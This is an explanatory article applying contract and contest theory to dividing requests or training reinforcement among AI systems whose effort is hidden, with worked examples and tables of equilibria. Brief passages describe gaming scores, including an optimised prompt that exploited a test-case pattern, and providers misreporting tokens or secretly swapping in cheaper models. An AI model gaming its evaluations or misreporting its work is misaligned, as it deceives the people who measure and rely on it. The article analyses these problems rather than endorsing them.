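# Dividing training signal or deployment share among AI systems whose effort cannot be observed

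## What is being divided, and what does it mean that effort cannot be observed?

Developers and buyers of AI systems often have to divide a fixed amount of something, such as user requests or reinforcement during training, among several systems. How they divide it affects how much effort the systems, or the firms behind them, put in, but they usually see only a noisy measure of that effort. Two branches of economics study such problems. Contract theory studies how one party can pay another for work it cannot observe, and contest theory studies what competitors spend to win prizes.

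For example, a company might have 1,000 coding requests a month and two AI assistants, A and B, from different providers. Before each month, it tests both assistants on 100 new tasks. This time A solves 62 and B solves 58. The gap is only weak evidence that A is better, because an assistant that solves 60% of such tasks in the long run will usually solve between 50 and 70 out of 100. The company can't see how hard either provider worked to get its score, but it still has to decide where to send the 1,000 requests.

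The company is the *principal*, the party that divides the resource. Each assistant, together with the provider that runs it, is an *agent*. *Effort* is costly work that raises the true quality of an agent's output and that the principal cannot see. An agent's *score* is its measured performance, and its *share* is the part of the resource it receives. The *allocation rule* is the function, announced in advance, that turns all the agents' scores into their shares.

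### Hidden effort

Economists call this problem *moral hazard*. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, traced it to asymmetric information. The principal cannot observe what the agent does, and so cannot write a contract that depends on it. In a related problem, adverse selection, the principal cannot observe what kind of agent it is dealing with. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, apply this distinction to systems built from language models. A's score of 62 could come from a better underlying model or from more work on the same model, and one test score cannot separate the two. The basic theory removes this ambiguity by assuming that the agents are identical.

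Effort can be partly observable, and how much the principal sees depends partly on what it spends on monitoring. A company that buys from an AI provider gets a token count on its bill (a token is the word or piece of a word that a language model handles as a unit), but the provider reports that count. The provider sees the whole process of generation and the user does not, so *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) develops a statistical test to catch providers that misreport the number. Even an accurate count measures computation, which may not be useful work. Rauba and colleagues list further gaps in what a model can see when it assigns tasks to other models. It does not see everything they have read, and it often receives an after-the-fact explanation instead of their reasoning.

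In the standard model, the principal can predict how much effort a contract will produce, even though it cannot observe that effort, because it knows the agent's costs and the odds of each result. But it cannot make payment depend on the effort itself. Holmström (2016) notes an oddity in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*: the best payment scheme looks like a statistician's inference from results back to effort, although the principal already knows what the effort will be.

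### Why a fixed resource is not a wage

The textbook remedy is to pay for results. Rauba and colleagues illustrate it with a gold miner who makes a $2,000 find two times in three when working hard and one time in three when shirking. Otherwise the yield is $500. On a fixed wage the miner shirks, and the employer's expected profit is $1,000. A $100 bonus for a $2,000 find is enough to make hard work worthwhile for the miner, and it raises the employer's expected profit to about $1,433.

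That employer could hire a second miner and pay a second bonus without reducing the first. The company with two assistants cannot do this with requests, because every request it sends to A is one that B does not get. The employer also keeps any bonus money it does not pay out, but a company with 1,000 bug fixes waiting gains nothing by leaving 200 of them undone.

It can, however, send those 200 to an outside system, at whatever loss of quality that involves. Leaving some of the resource with none of the competing agents is called *withholding*. A company that always hands out all 1,000 requests gives A and B the same combined total however well they perform, so neither loses anything if both slacken equally. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmström, 1982) addresses a related problem, in which team members divide their joint output and are tempted to let the others work. There, the principal's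 role is to run schemes in which the total paid out need not equal the total produced. Withholding applies that idea to requests. The threat to withhold has to be believable, but a principal with no decent outside system will be tempted to hand out every request anyway once the scores are in and the work is waiting.

### The basic model

Suppose there are two identical agents. Each picks an effort *e*, and its score is

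*s* = *e* + noise,

where the noise averages zero and covers such things as which test tasks happened to come up. Effort costs *e*²/2, so each further bit costs more than the last. The whole resource is worth 1 to an agent, and half of it is worth half as much. For now nobody engages in *gaming*, which means raising the score by means that do not raise true quality. Each agent then maximises

expected share − *e*²/2.

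A little more effort costs *e* per unit (the derivative of *e*²/2). What it brings in is the *marginal incentive*: the rate at which the agent's expected share rises with its own effort, while the other agent's effort stays where it is. The agent adds effort until the two are equal:

*e* = marginal incentive.

This is the first-order condition, and in this model an allocation rule affects effort only through its right-hand side. If the marginal incentive is 0.3, each agent makes an effort of 0.3 and bears a cost of 0.045. Under a rule that always gives out the whole resource, identical agents still expect half each, as they would if neither had worked, so each ends up with 0.455 instead of 0.5. The company gets better assistants, but both agents would be better off if they could agree to make no effort. When the noise is very small, the condition can give an effort so high that an agent would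 do better to make none, and then it no longer describes what agents will do.

The agents are assumed to spend effort they cannot recover, whether or not they win anything. *Simultaneous Contests with Equal Sharing Allocation of Prizes* (2022) describes contests in general this way, as situations where players make costly and irreversible investments to win prizes. The assumption fits a provider that spends weeks tuning its assistant before the test. It fits less well if the provider spends computation on each request, because a provider that receives no requests has nothing to spend computation on.

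The agents are also indifferent to risk, which in Holmström's 1979 setting would remove the problem of hidden effort. The principal could rent the business to the agent for a fixed fee, and the agent, now working for itself, would choose the right effort. Holmström assumed risk-averse agents for this reason. Here there is no fee, a share cannot fall below zero, and the shares cannot add up to more than one, so hidden effort remains a problem even when agents are indifferent to risk.

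### Three allocation rules

Under a *winner-take-all rule*, the agent with the highest score receives the whole resource. If A scores 62 and B scores 58, A gets all 1,000 requests and B gets none. Before the test, A's expected share is its probability of coming first.

A *rank-based rule* gives each place a fixed share. If first place gets 70% and second place 30%, the same scores give A 700 requests and B 300. A's expected share is 0.3 + 0.4 × (its probability of coming first). Winner-take-all is the extreme case, with 100% for first place. The economists Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen began the study of such schemes for workers in 1981, calling them tournaments.

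Under a *target-relative rule*, the agents whose scores reach a level fixed in advance divide the resource equally, and the others receive nothing. With a target of 55, A and B get 500 requests each. With a target of 60, A gets all 1,000, and with a target of 65, neither qualifies and the company withholds all the requests. If A reaches the target with probability *p* and B, independently, with probability *q*, A's expected share is *p*(1 − *q*/2), because A gets everything when only A succeeds and half when both do. If *p* and *q* are both 0.6, each agent's expected share is 0.42, and the company expects to send the remaining 0.16 elsewhere.

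The literature has no single name for the target-relative rule, so results about it are easy to miss. *Simultaneous Contests* calls it equal sharing allocation and associates it with contests that decide by explicit criteria. *The Contest Game for Crowdsourcing Reviews* (2023) calls it "standard equal sharing", while *Contest Design with Threshold Objectives* (2021) describes a prize that players divide equally if their output exceeds a "reserve output level". In contract theory, the survey *Combinatorial Contract Design* (2025) distinguishes the case where each agent has its own observable outcome from the case where the principal sees a single result for the whole project. For the first case, *Multi-agent contract design with a budget* (Goel and Hann-Caruthers, 2024) describes "successful-get-everything" contracts, a wider class in which the successful agents may also divide the budget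 unequally.

### What "effort" could mean for an AI system

Holmström cautions against taking the word "effort" literally, even for people. For an AI system, it could mean at least three things, and the theory applies under different conditions for each.

A provider choosing how much to compute is the closest fit to ordinary economics, because the agent is a firm. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig et al., 2024) points out that language models generate text partly at random, so a customer may be unable to tell which quality of model produced it. A provider can therefore run a cheaper model without telling the customer.

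*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) models this with an agent that secretly chooses both a language model and a number of tokens *x*. Accuracy rises with tokens and then levels off, following *M*(1 − exp(−*kx*)), where *M* is the language model's ceiling and *k* sets how fast accuracy approaches it. The agent receives a fraction α of the value produced and pays *c* per token, so it adds tokens until α*Mk* exp(−*kx*) = *c*. This is the same first-order condition as before, but small incentives now have a different effect. With a cost of *e*²/2, the marginal cost of effort starts at zero, so any incentive draws some work. Here, an agent whose α is below *c*/(*Mk*) uses no tokens at all. If that threshold is 0.04 and only one language model is available, the principal does best to offer its square root, 0.2, which brings accuracy to 80% of the ceiling. With two language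 models available, a slightly larger α can also make the agent switch from the cheaper one to the more expensive one, so quality can jump. These results concern a wage, since α is a fraction of the agent's own output and takes nothing from other agents.

*Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) models providers competing for a fixed demand. A provider's profit is its market share times its margin per request. In one version, the provider offering the best value, meaning quality minus price, wins every user. In the other, users spread across providers, with more going to those that offer better value. Users may also abstain, much as a principal may withhold training signal or deployment share. In one example, a provider can answer with 70% accuracy at a cost of $0.25 or 90% accuracy at a cost of $1. It charges 25% above cost, and its users value each percentage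 point of accuracy at $0.02. The provider beats its only rival in either mode, so it picks the expensive one, which earns it $0.25 per request instead of about $0.06. The combined gain to users and provider drops from $1.15 to $0.80.

A provider that bills by the token can earn more by computing more, so the danger is that it wastes computation, whereas the basic model predicts that it will put in too little effort. The theory of hidden effort applies only if the provider bears the cost of effort itself, as it would at a flat price per request, and wants the extra requests that a larger deployment share brings. A provider short of computing capacity may not want them.

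A language model may itself change its behaviour according to what it expects to follow from its score, without any firm adjusting anything. This requires much more of the model than when a firm makes the adjustments, because the model has to know the rule, foresee how its work will change its share, and value that share.

The last condition can fail on its own. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, let models either keep a local reward of 0.35 or pay a fee *k* to uncover a hazard facing another agent. Paying brought the model a private fraction α of a team benefit worth 1, so a model concerned only with its own payoff should pay when α is above 0.35 + *k*. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra switched close to that threshold, with average errors of 0.013, 0.030 and 0.024. Claude Fable 5 paid in 97.9% of the decisions where paying left it worse off,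 although it ranked the payoffs correctly every time in a separate check. Opus 4.8 paid in 46.3% of such decisions, so a model with a small error in its switching point can still often act in ways that its payoff does not explain. In some of their stated reasons, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 accepted the loss and put the other agent's safety first. Malenfant also gave the payoffs as explicit numbers, which leaves open whether a model would value receiving more of a company's bug fixes next month.

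A developer may be dividing reinforcement instead of requests. If a system's share sets how strongly training reinforces the behaviour behind its score, then behaviour that earns a larger share becomes more common. The system can drift towards the effort that a share-maximising agent would have chosen, even if it doesn't expect or want anything. In this case, "valuing the share" means that the share feeds into the training updates. The updates must also penalise effort, for example through a penalty on long answers, because otherwise effort keeps rising for as long as it brings any gain.

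Simple learners do behave this way in some models. Sreenivas and Larson had both principal and agent learn by bandit algorithms, which try options repeatedly and favour those that have given the highest rewards, and the pair ended close to the predicted equilibrium. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that if providers change their level of computation one at a time, whenever a change raises profit, they reach an equilibrium in finitely many steps. The proof relies on there being finitely many computation levels.

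Optimising a language model can raise its score in many ways besides increasing its effort. Malenfant used an automatic optimiser to rewrite the instructions for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 without changing the model's weights. Team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the rate at which the model paid to uncover the hazard fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The new instructions relied on a pattern in the test cases, in which the hazardous option always had the highest visible value. When Malenfant changed that pattern, team success fell to 12.5% under one alteration and to zero under another.

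## How much effort does division by rank draw, and when is winner-take-all best?

Under a winner-take-all rule, an agent's marginal incentive is the rate at which extra effort raises its probability of coming first. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, calculated this rate for two workers competing for a prize such as a promotion. Their calculation applies almost unchanged to assistants A and B.

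### Two equal agents

Call A's effort *a* and B's effort *b*. A comes first if

*a* + A's noise > *b* + B's noise,

which is the same as

B's noise − A's noise < *a* − *b*.

Only the difference in luck matters. Let *G*(*x*) be the probability that this difference is below *x*, and let *g*(*x*) be the slope of *G* at *x*, which is the probability density of the difference. A wins with probability *G*(*a* − *b*). If A adds a little effort while B's effort stays where it is, that probability rises at the rate *g*(*a* − *b*), so A stops when *a* = *g*(*a* − *b*). B faces the same condition with the letters swapped. Equal agents end up making equal efforts, the difference between them is zero, and each makes an effort of

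*e* = *g*(0).

The quantity *g*(0) measures how often luck leaves two equal agents almost tied, which is when slightly more effort changes who wins.

Suppose each agent's noise is normal, independent of the other's, with standard deviation σ. The difference then has variance 2σ² and standard deviation σ√2. A normal density has height 1/(standard deviation × √(2π)) at its centre, so

*g*(0) = 1/(2σ√π) ≈ 0.28/σ.

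With σ = 1, each agent makes an effort of 0.28.

A 70–30 division by rank weakens the incentive, because an agent gains only 0.4 of the resource by winning instead of losing. Effort drops to 0.4 × 0.28, or 0.11. In general, the effort of two equal agents is the gap between the first and second shares multiplied by *g*(0), so winner-take-all, which has the largest gap, draws more effort from them than any other division by rank.

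Halving the noise doubles the effort. The company can halve the noise by testing each assistant on 400 tasks instead of 100, since the standard deviation of an average falls with the square root of the number of tasks. An unusually hard test set lowers both scores equally, so it does not affect the comparison.

Noise lowers effort when a company divides requests, because the company cannot charge the loser and the widest gap it can create between winner and loser is 1. Lazear and Rosen concluded that noise need not reduce effort, but their firm could set any prizes it liked, so it could offset more noise with a wider gap. For example, if a unit of effort is worth 1 to the firm and σ = 1, the efficient effort is 1, and the firm gets it by paying the winner about 2.77 and charging the loser 0.77. A company dividing requests cannot do this, so Lazear and Rosen's best-known result, that prizes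 can work as well as paying each worker for output, does not apply to it.

### When the score has little noise or none

The first-order condition fails when the noise is very small, here at about σ = 0.28. At that point the formula gives an effort of 1, whose cost of 0.5 equals the agent's whole expected share. Lazear and Rosen note that contests of this kind have a stable pair of efforts only if chance plays a large enough part.

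In the extreme case, the score equals effort exactly. Economists call this an all-pay contest, because the loser can't recover its effort either. No fixed pair of efforts is stable. If A knew B would make an effort of 0.5, A would make 0.51 and take everything. B would then go slightly higher, and the two would keep raising their efforts until one did better to give up, at which point the other would have no reason to work.

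The equilibrium is for each agent to be unpredictable. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that the rival's effort is below *x*. An effort of *x* wins with that probability and costs *x*²/2. An agent will only mix between efforts that pay equally well, and the lowest of them, zero, pays nothing. So

*F*(*x*) − *x*²/2 = 0, or *F*(*x*) = *x*²/2,

for efforts between 0 and √2, where the cost reaches the value of the whole resource. The density is *x*, and the mean effort is the integral of *x*² from 0 to √2, which is (√2)³/3, or about 0.94. This is the simplest case of an equilibrium that Baranski and Goel (2025), in *The effect of competition in contests*, derive for any number of agents and a wide range of costs. A provider would not have to toss coins to behave this way. It is enough that its rival can't tell in which months it will work hard on its assistant.

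The mean effort of 0.94 is close to the most that any rule could achieve with two equal agents. An agent won't bear an expected cost greater than its expected share of one half, so with a cost of *e*²/2 its average effort can't exceed 1. A little noise raises average effort. With σ = 0.29, each agent makes a steady effort of 0.97, because steady effort costs less than effort that swings between 0 and 1.41 around a similar average.

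But the company sends its requests to the winner, not the average assistant. The winner's effort averages 1.13 in the noiseless contest, so the company still does best with an exact score.

### Unequal ability

So far neither agent has had an advantage. Now suppose that A runs on a better underlying model, so that at equal effort its score is higher by *d* on average. A's marginal incentive becomes *g*(*a* − *b* + *d*), and because the normal density is symmetric, B's is the same number. Both therefore make an effort of *g*(*d*), which is lower than *g*(0). With σ = 1:

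| A's head start *d* | Effort of each agent | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 76% |
| 2 | 0.10 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.03 | 98% |

The favourite slackens because it will probably win anyway, and the underdog because it will probably lose.

Lazear and Rosen, who treat the abler worker as one with lower costs of effort, propose a handicap. If the company adds *d* points to B's score, the contest is even again and both efforts return to 0.28. But half the requests then go to the weaker assistant, which can leave the company worse off. If *d* = 2 and A's head start is real quality, the average request without a handicap goes to a system of quality 0.10 + 0.92 × 2, or about 1.95. With the full handicap, that average falls to 0.28 + 0.5 × 2, or 1.28, even though effort nearly triples. For the full handicap to benefit the company in this example, the cost of effort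 would have to be only about a fifth as high. A developer dividing reinforcement may still prefer the handicap, since it may care more about how much both systems improve than about which is ahead this round.

The other remedy is to have systems compete only against others of similar ability. A company could hold one contest among the strongest systems and another among cheap ones, but it would have to assign systems to contests itself. Lazear and Rosen show that when only the workers know their own ability, the weaker ones do not choose the weaker league, because the stronger one has better prizes. They expect firms to use past performance and other credentials to decide who may compete where, and a company could use last quarter's scores in the same way.

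### Three agents and the shape of the noise

With two agents, second place is last place, and a share for coming last only weakens the incentive. With three, the company has a real choice between giving everything to the winner and giving half each to the top two.

Giebe and Gürtler (2026), in *When is a contest "additive"?*, write out the first-order condition for three equal agents, and for these two rules it has a simple reading. To win a single prize, an agent must beat the better of its two rivals. To win one of two half-prizes, it need only beat the worse. Let *f* be the density of one agent's noise and *F* the probability that the noise falls below a given level. At equal effort, an agent is almost tied with its better rival with density

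*K* = ∫ 2*F*(*x*) *f*(*x*)² d*x*,

and almost tied with its worse rival with density

*L* = ∫ 2(1 − *F*(*x*)) *f*(*x*)² d*x*.

Let *K* measure how common near-ties with the better rival are, and *L* how common near-ties with the worse rival are. The marginal incentive is *K* under winner-take-all and *L*/2 under the two half-prizes, so sharing draws more effort only if *L* is more than twice *K*.

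For normal noise with σ = 1, *K* and *L* both equal 0.28 because the bell curve is symmetric. One prize gives a marginal incentive of 0.28, and two half-prizes give 0.14. With three agents, the symmetry also means that effort depends only on the gap between the first and last shares, not on the second share.

Pareto noise with exponent 2 exceeds any level *x* above 1 with probability 1/*x*². (Subtracting a constant makes it average zero and changes nothing else.) Most draws lie close to 1, but one in nine exceeds 3 and one in a hundred exceeds 10. Here *F*(*x*) = 1 − 1/*x*² and *f*(*x*) = 2/*x*³, which gives *K* = 0.46 and *L* = 1.14. One prize now gives a marginal incentive of 0.46 and two half-prizes give 0.57, because the better rival has often been too lucky for any reasonable effort to match, while the worse rival is nearly always close enough to beat.

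These are marginal incentives, and they equal efforts only if costs are steep enough. A cost of *e*²/2 is steep enough with normal noise, but not with this Pareto noise and two half-prizes, because an agent at an effort of 0.57 gains slightly by working less. If the cost doubles to *e*², the first-order condition does describe the equilibrium, and efforts are 0.23 with one prize and 0.29 with two. *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2018) gives the general requirement that the noise be spread widely enough, given the size and curvature of the costs.

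Their main result concerns the *hazard rate* of the noise, defined as

*f*(*x*) / (1 − *F*(*x*)).

This is the density of the noise at *x* among draws that are at least *x*. Engineers use the same ratio for the rate at which machines that have reached age *x* break down. The ratio rises with *x* for normal noise, is constant for exponential noise, and falls as 2/*x* for Pareto noise with exponent 2.

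A very large contest shows why this ratio matters. *Success functions in large contests* (Azrieli and Chambers, 2024) models a contest in which every agent above a cutoff score wins, and the cutoff adjusts until the prizes exactly use up the budget. Suppose 1,000 equal agents compete and the winners split the budget equally. If an agent needs luck of at least *x* to reach the cutoff, a fraction 1 − *F*(*x*) of the agents win, and each receives 1/(1,000 × (1 − *F*(*x*))). Extra effort raises an agent's chance of winning at the rate *f*(*x*). The marginal incentive is the product of the two, which is the hazard rate at *x* divided by 1,000. The principal should therefore set the cutoff where the hazard rate is highest, which means as few winners as possible if the rate rises throughout and as few losers as possible if it falls throughout.

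Drugov and Ryvkin prove the corresponding result for any number of equal agents who care only about expected shares. The best division by rank gives equal shares to some number of top places and nothing to the rest. Winner-take-all is best when the noise has an increasing hazard rate, and equal shares for everyone but the last are best when the hazard rate is decreasing. With exponential noise, all divisions that give the last place nothing draw the same effort. For some distributions, the hazard rate rises and then falls, and the best number of winners is between these extremes. In two of the paper's examples with ten agents, it is three in one and either four or five in the other. For such noise, the best number of winners never falls as more agents join.

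The number of prizes can greatly affect the incentive for effort. With ten agents and Pareto noise of exponent 1, nine equal prizes give a marginal incentive of 0.091, five times the 0.018 from a single prize.

Drugov and Ryvkin show that if the noise is symmetric, the best number of winners is always less than half the number of agents, however heavy the tails. So with symmetric noise and three or four agents, winner-take-all is best.

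A test like the company's fairly clearly favours one winner, because a score averaged over 100 separate tasks has nearly normal noise. Long-tailed luck is more plausible when the score measures downloads or revenue, where one viral success can outweigh everything else. Drugov and Ryvkin give creative products and finance as examples.

Even there, sharing may have no advantage, because luck may multiply effort instead of adding to it, a possibility Giebe and Gürtler study. The relevant quantity is then the hazard rate multiplied by the level of luck. For the Pareto noise above, that is 2/*x* × *x*, which is 2 everywhere, so the two half-prizes lose their advantage. With exponential luck, all divisions tie in the additive model, but winner-take-all is best in the multiplicative one. A principal would have to know both how luck enters the score and how it is distributed, and it could learn little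 about either from a handful of past results.

Effort also depends on the number of agents. Under winner-take-all with normal noise and σ = 1, Drugov and Ryvkin's formula gives a marginal incentive of 0.28 for two or three agents, 0.26 for four and 0.15 for ten. Total effort, the usual objective in this literature, still rises from 0.56 with two agents to 1.54 with ten. A company that uses only the winner should care about effort per agent, which falls with each equal assistant added beyond the third.

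### Why the published results seem to disagree

Some proofs show that winner-take-all is best, and others show that every agent except the last-ranked should receive the same share. These results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about noise, costs and what the agents know about one another. The table gives the average effort of three agents under several sets of assumptions. In all the noiseless cases, the agents either randomise their effort or vary it with their ability.

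| Assumptions | One prize | Two half-prizes |
|---|---|---|
| Normal noise, σ = 1, cost *e*²/2 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Pareto noise, exponent 2, cost *e*² | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Chance of winning proportional to effort, cost *e*²/2 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| No noise, equal ability, cost *e* | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| No noise, equal ability, cost *e*²/2 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| No noise, private ability, cost *e* or 2*e* | 0.25 | 0.19 |
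| No noise, private ability, cost *e*²/2 or *e*² | 0.59 | 0.58 |

The third row is the Tullock contest, a standard model in which each agent's chance of first place is its effort divided by everyone's total effort. A formula that turns efforts into chances of winning each prize is called a *contest success function*. With two half-prizes, the agents who did not come first compete for second place in the same way. Schweinzer and Segev showed in 2012 that a single prize is best in such contests. Drugov and Ryvkin's explanation is that the Tullock contest is equivalent to one with Gumbel noise, which has a slightly lopsided bell-shaped distribution and an increasing hazard rate.

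Fang, Noe and Strack (2020), the starting point for Baranski and Goel, removed the noise and assumed that all agents are equally able and know it. Competition then leaves the agents with no expected net gain. When three agents divide a resource worth 1, each bears an expected cost of one third under either rule, so the rules differ only in how much effort they draw for that cost. In an example where each further unit of effort costs more than the last, efforts spread evenly between 0 and 1.41 under winner-take-all, while none exceeds 1 under two half-prizes. Because efforts vary less under sharing, the same expected cost yields a higher average effort, 0.79 per agent against 0.71 under winner-take-all. The two rules tie if each unit costs the same, and winner-take-all draws more effort if later units cost less.

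This result depends on the goal being high *average* effort. Under winner-take-all, the winner handles every request, and its effort averages 1.06. Under two half-prizes, the top two handle the requests, and their efforts average 0.88. Splitting the prize therefore draws more work from the three providers but gives the company's users worse answers. A buyer who only wants good answers would prefer winner-take-all, though a developer trying to improve all three systems might still prefer sharing.

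Moldovanu and Sela, in 2001, also left out noise, but they let each agent know its own ability and not its rivals'. They found that one prize is always best if costs are linear or if each further unit of effort costs less than the last. The sixth row of the table shows why in a small case. Each agent is equally likely to be strong, with a cost of *e*, or weak, with a cost of 2*e*. In equilibrium every strong agent makes more effort than every weak one. A strong agent could always match the highest effort of a weak one at half the cost, so competition cannot remove all its profit. That profit is 0.125 with one prize and 0.1875 with two half-prizes, because the second prize raises the expected winnings of a strong agent that only just outdoes the weak ones. Sharing raises the average effort of weak agents from 0.04 to 0.10, but it lowers that of strong ones from 0.46 to 0.27.

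Moldovanu and Sela assumed a continuous range of abilities, and Sisak conjectured in a survey that with only a few possible types, several prizes might be best even when costs are linear. Baranski and Goel disproved this for the case where every agent's type comes from the same distribution. The rules tie when agents are known to have equal ability, but any uncertainty about ability makes winner-take-all the unique best rule for linear costs, and for costs that rise more and more slowly as effort increases.

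Both forces are present when ability is private and costs rise ever faster, as in the basic model. Zhang (2024), in *Optimal contests with incomplete information and convex effort costs*, finds that winner-take-all is best if a certain condition on abilities and costs holds, and that otherwise several prizes of decreasing size may do better. The two schemes are nearly tied in the last row of the table, with 0.589 for one prize and 0.584 for two half-prizes. When contestants do not differ in ability, sharing does clearly better, as the fifth row shows. In the family of cases Zhang works through, more steeply rising costs favor gentler competition, and a wider spread of ability favors fiercer competition. As the number of contestants grows, the best prizes first become more unequal and then more equal. This fits a result by Olszewski and Siegel, discussed by Zhang, that many prizes of decreasing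 size are best once the contest is large enough.

For two or three providers and a test of moderate length, the models with noisy scores seem to fit best, because the company's scores are a very inexact measure of effort. A very long test would reduce the noise and make the all-pay results more relevant. Providers would then need to judge each other's ability, and they may be able to learn a good deal about it from public benchmark results. The company's problem probably involves both private ability and a noisy score, but none of these models includes both.

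Some companies will not want to depend on one provider and may cap each provider's share of requests at, say, 60%, which rules out winner-take-all. *Optimal grading contests* (Goel, 2022) shows that giving all the rest to second place, the closest split to winner-take-all, can be a mistake. In a setting with private ability and linear costs, larger middle prizes make the less able work harder but make the most able more willing to settle for less than first prize. Which effect is larger depends on how ability is distributed. For some distributions, it is best to divide what remains after first prize equally among all the middle places, even though winner-take-all would be best without the cap.

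### What people do in the laboratory

All these results assume agents who calculate correctly and care only about their expected share. Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2018), in *Winner-Take-All and Proportional-Prize Contests*, tested how people behave in three contests. In the first, the best performer took the whole prize. In the second, a lottery awarded the whole prize, with each contestant's chance proportional to performance. In the third, the contestants divided the prize in proportion to performance. Both predicted and observed effort were highest when the best performer took the whole prize.

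Theory predicts the same equilibrium effort in the other two contests, the lottery and the proportional division, because an agent that cares only about its expected share should be indifferent between a 30% chance of 1,000 requests and 300 requests for certain. *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests* (Sheremeta, Masters and Cason, 2012), an earlier version of the study, reports that people nevertheless worked harder in the lotteries and ended up with lower and more unequal payoffs. The experimenters added random noise to performance and separately measured the subjects' attitudes to risk, to other people's payoffs and to winning itself. A firm may not care about winning for its own sake as some people do, so this extra effort is a poor guide to what a provider would do.

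Those contestants could not opt out. *Entry into Winner-Take-All and Proportional-Prize Contests* (Cason, Masters and Sheremeta, 2010) reports a separate experiment in which people of unequal ability chose whether to enter. The ranking reversed, and proportional division attracted more entrants and produced more total achievement than a single prize, because it discouraged weaker contestants less.

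The basic model produces the same reversal if taking part has its own cost. Suppose A has a head start of 2 and each provider must spend 0.1 to connect its assistant to the company's systems. Under winner-take-all, B would win only 8% of the time, so it stays away, and A gets all the requests without making any effort. Under a 70–30 division by rank, B expects a third of the requests and enters, and both make an effort of about 0.04. In a single month, that small gain in effort isn't worth sending a third of the requests to the weaker assistant, so the company would need some other reason to keep B in business, such as the price A might charge without a rival.

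## What changes when the share depends on reaching a target?

If requests are divided between two assistants by rank, the pair still receives all of them even when both make little effort. Under a target-relative rule, both can miss the target and receive nothing, so they can no longer both reduce their effort without risking their share.

### Dividing a budget among those that succeed

In the simplest version, each task either succeeds or fails. Goel and Hann-Caruthers (2024), in *Luce contracts*, study a principal whose budget, such as a restricted fund, has no other use, and several agents who each work on a separate task. Each agent chooses its probability of success, and each further increase in that probability takes more effort than the last. The contract sets each agent's fraction of the budget for every possible set of successes. The budget is too small to make even one agent certain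 to succeed.

Take two agents and let a success probability of *p* cost *p*². A little more probability then costs 2*p* per unit, and A raises *p* until this equals the extra share it can expect from succeeding instead of failing. If the successful agents divide the budget equally and B succeeds with probability *q*, A's expected share is *p*(1 − *q*/2), as under the target-relative rule. Success is therefore worth 1 − *q*/2 to A, so

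2*p* = 1 − *q*/2,

and equal agents both choose 0.4. The same method gives the other rows of this table:

| Contract | A's success probability | B's success probability |
|---|---|---|
| Successful agents divide the budget equally | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Everything to A if it succeeds, otherwise to B if it succeeds | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Half the budget for each success | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Half the budget each, but only if both succeed | 0 | 0 |

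The last contract fails because each agent's reward depends on the other's success. If B succeeds with probability 0.4, A's best reply is to succeed with probability 0.1. B's best reply to that is 0.025, and so on down to zero.

Goel and Hann-Caruthers prove that every optimal contract pays out the whole budget whenever anyone succeeds, and pays nothing to those that fail. Part of the proof is short. If failure pays nothing, an agent's average reward is its success probability times what success is worth to it, and in equilibrium success is worth 2*p*. The two average rewards therefore add up to 2*p*² + 2*q*². They cannot exceed the probability that at least one agent succeeds, because the budget is 1 and the principal pays out only after a success:

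2*p*² + 2*q*² ≤ *p* + *q* − *pq*.

For equal agents, this means *p* is at most 0.4. A contract that distributes everything after any success reaches this limit, and no other contract can then raise one agent's probability without lowering the other's.

The harder part is to show that a contract with money left over can always be changed to raise every agent's probability of success. Adding the leftover money to one agent's reward may not work. Suppose each agent gets half the budget if it alone succeeds, and neither gets anything if both do. Both then choose a success probability of 0.2. If the principal doubles A's reward, A's probability rises to 0.43, but B's falls to 0.14 because B is now less likely to be the only one to succeed. Goel and Hann-Caruthers show that some other adjustment always raises both probabilities.

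Equal division draws more effort than separate bonuses because an agent that succeeds alone also receives the other's share. To get a success probability of 0.4 from each agent with separate bonuses, the principal would have to promise 0.8 per success, and would owe 1.6 if both succeeded. Equal division never pays more than 1 in total. As the number of identical agents grows, each agent's success probability falls slowly, to 0.35 with three and 0.21 with ten.

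A *Luce contract* can divide the budget unequally. It gives each agent a weight, and the successful agents share the budget in proportion to their weights. If A, B and C have weights of 2, 1 and 1 and all succeed, A gets half. If only A and B succeed, A gets two thirds. The contract can also rank agents by priority, so that those in a lower class receive something only if everyone above them fails. Goel and Hann-Caruthers show that the principal never needs a more complicated contract. With ten agents, the principal then has to choose nine quantities instead of 4,097.

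Weights should reflect how much the principal values each agent's success, which may have little to do with how able the agent is. Suppose B's costs are twice A's and the principal values both successes equally. Equal division gives success probabilities of 0.45 and 0.19, a total of about 0.65, while strict priority for either agent gives 0.63. With two agents and quadratic costs, equal division is best whenever the principal values both successes equally, however unequal the costs. If the agents are equally able but A's success is worth more, A's weight should rise, and strict priority for A is best once its success is worth at least 2.5 times B's. It is an open question whether costs matter as little with more agents or other cost functions.

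In the theorem, the principal can withhold everything when nobody succeeds, which happens 36% of the time under equal division. A company that must hand out all its requests would have to divide them even then. If it divides them equally, success is always worth half the resource, because it raises an agent's share from nothing to half when the other agent succeeds and from half to everything when the other fails. Both agents then choose 0.25, the same as with separate half-budget bonuses, so equal division loses its advantage when the company cannot withhold.

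### Capping the reward for a high score

A company usually sees a score, not just a pass or fail, so it can combine a target with a ranking. Letina, Liu and Netzer (2023), in *Optimal contest design*, study one combination, the all-pay contest with a cap. The higher score wins, but scores above the cap count as equal to it, so two agents that both reach the cap have an even chance of winning, or get equal shares if the prize is divisible. The principal always awards the whole prize.

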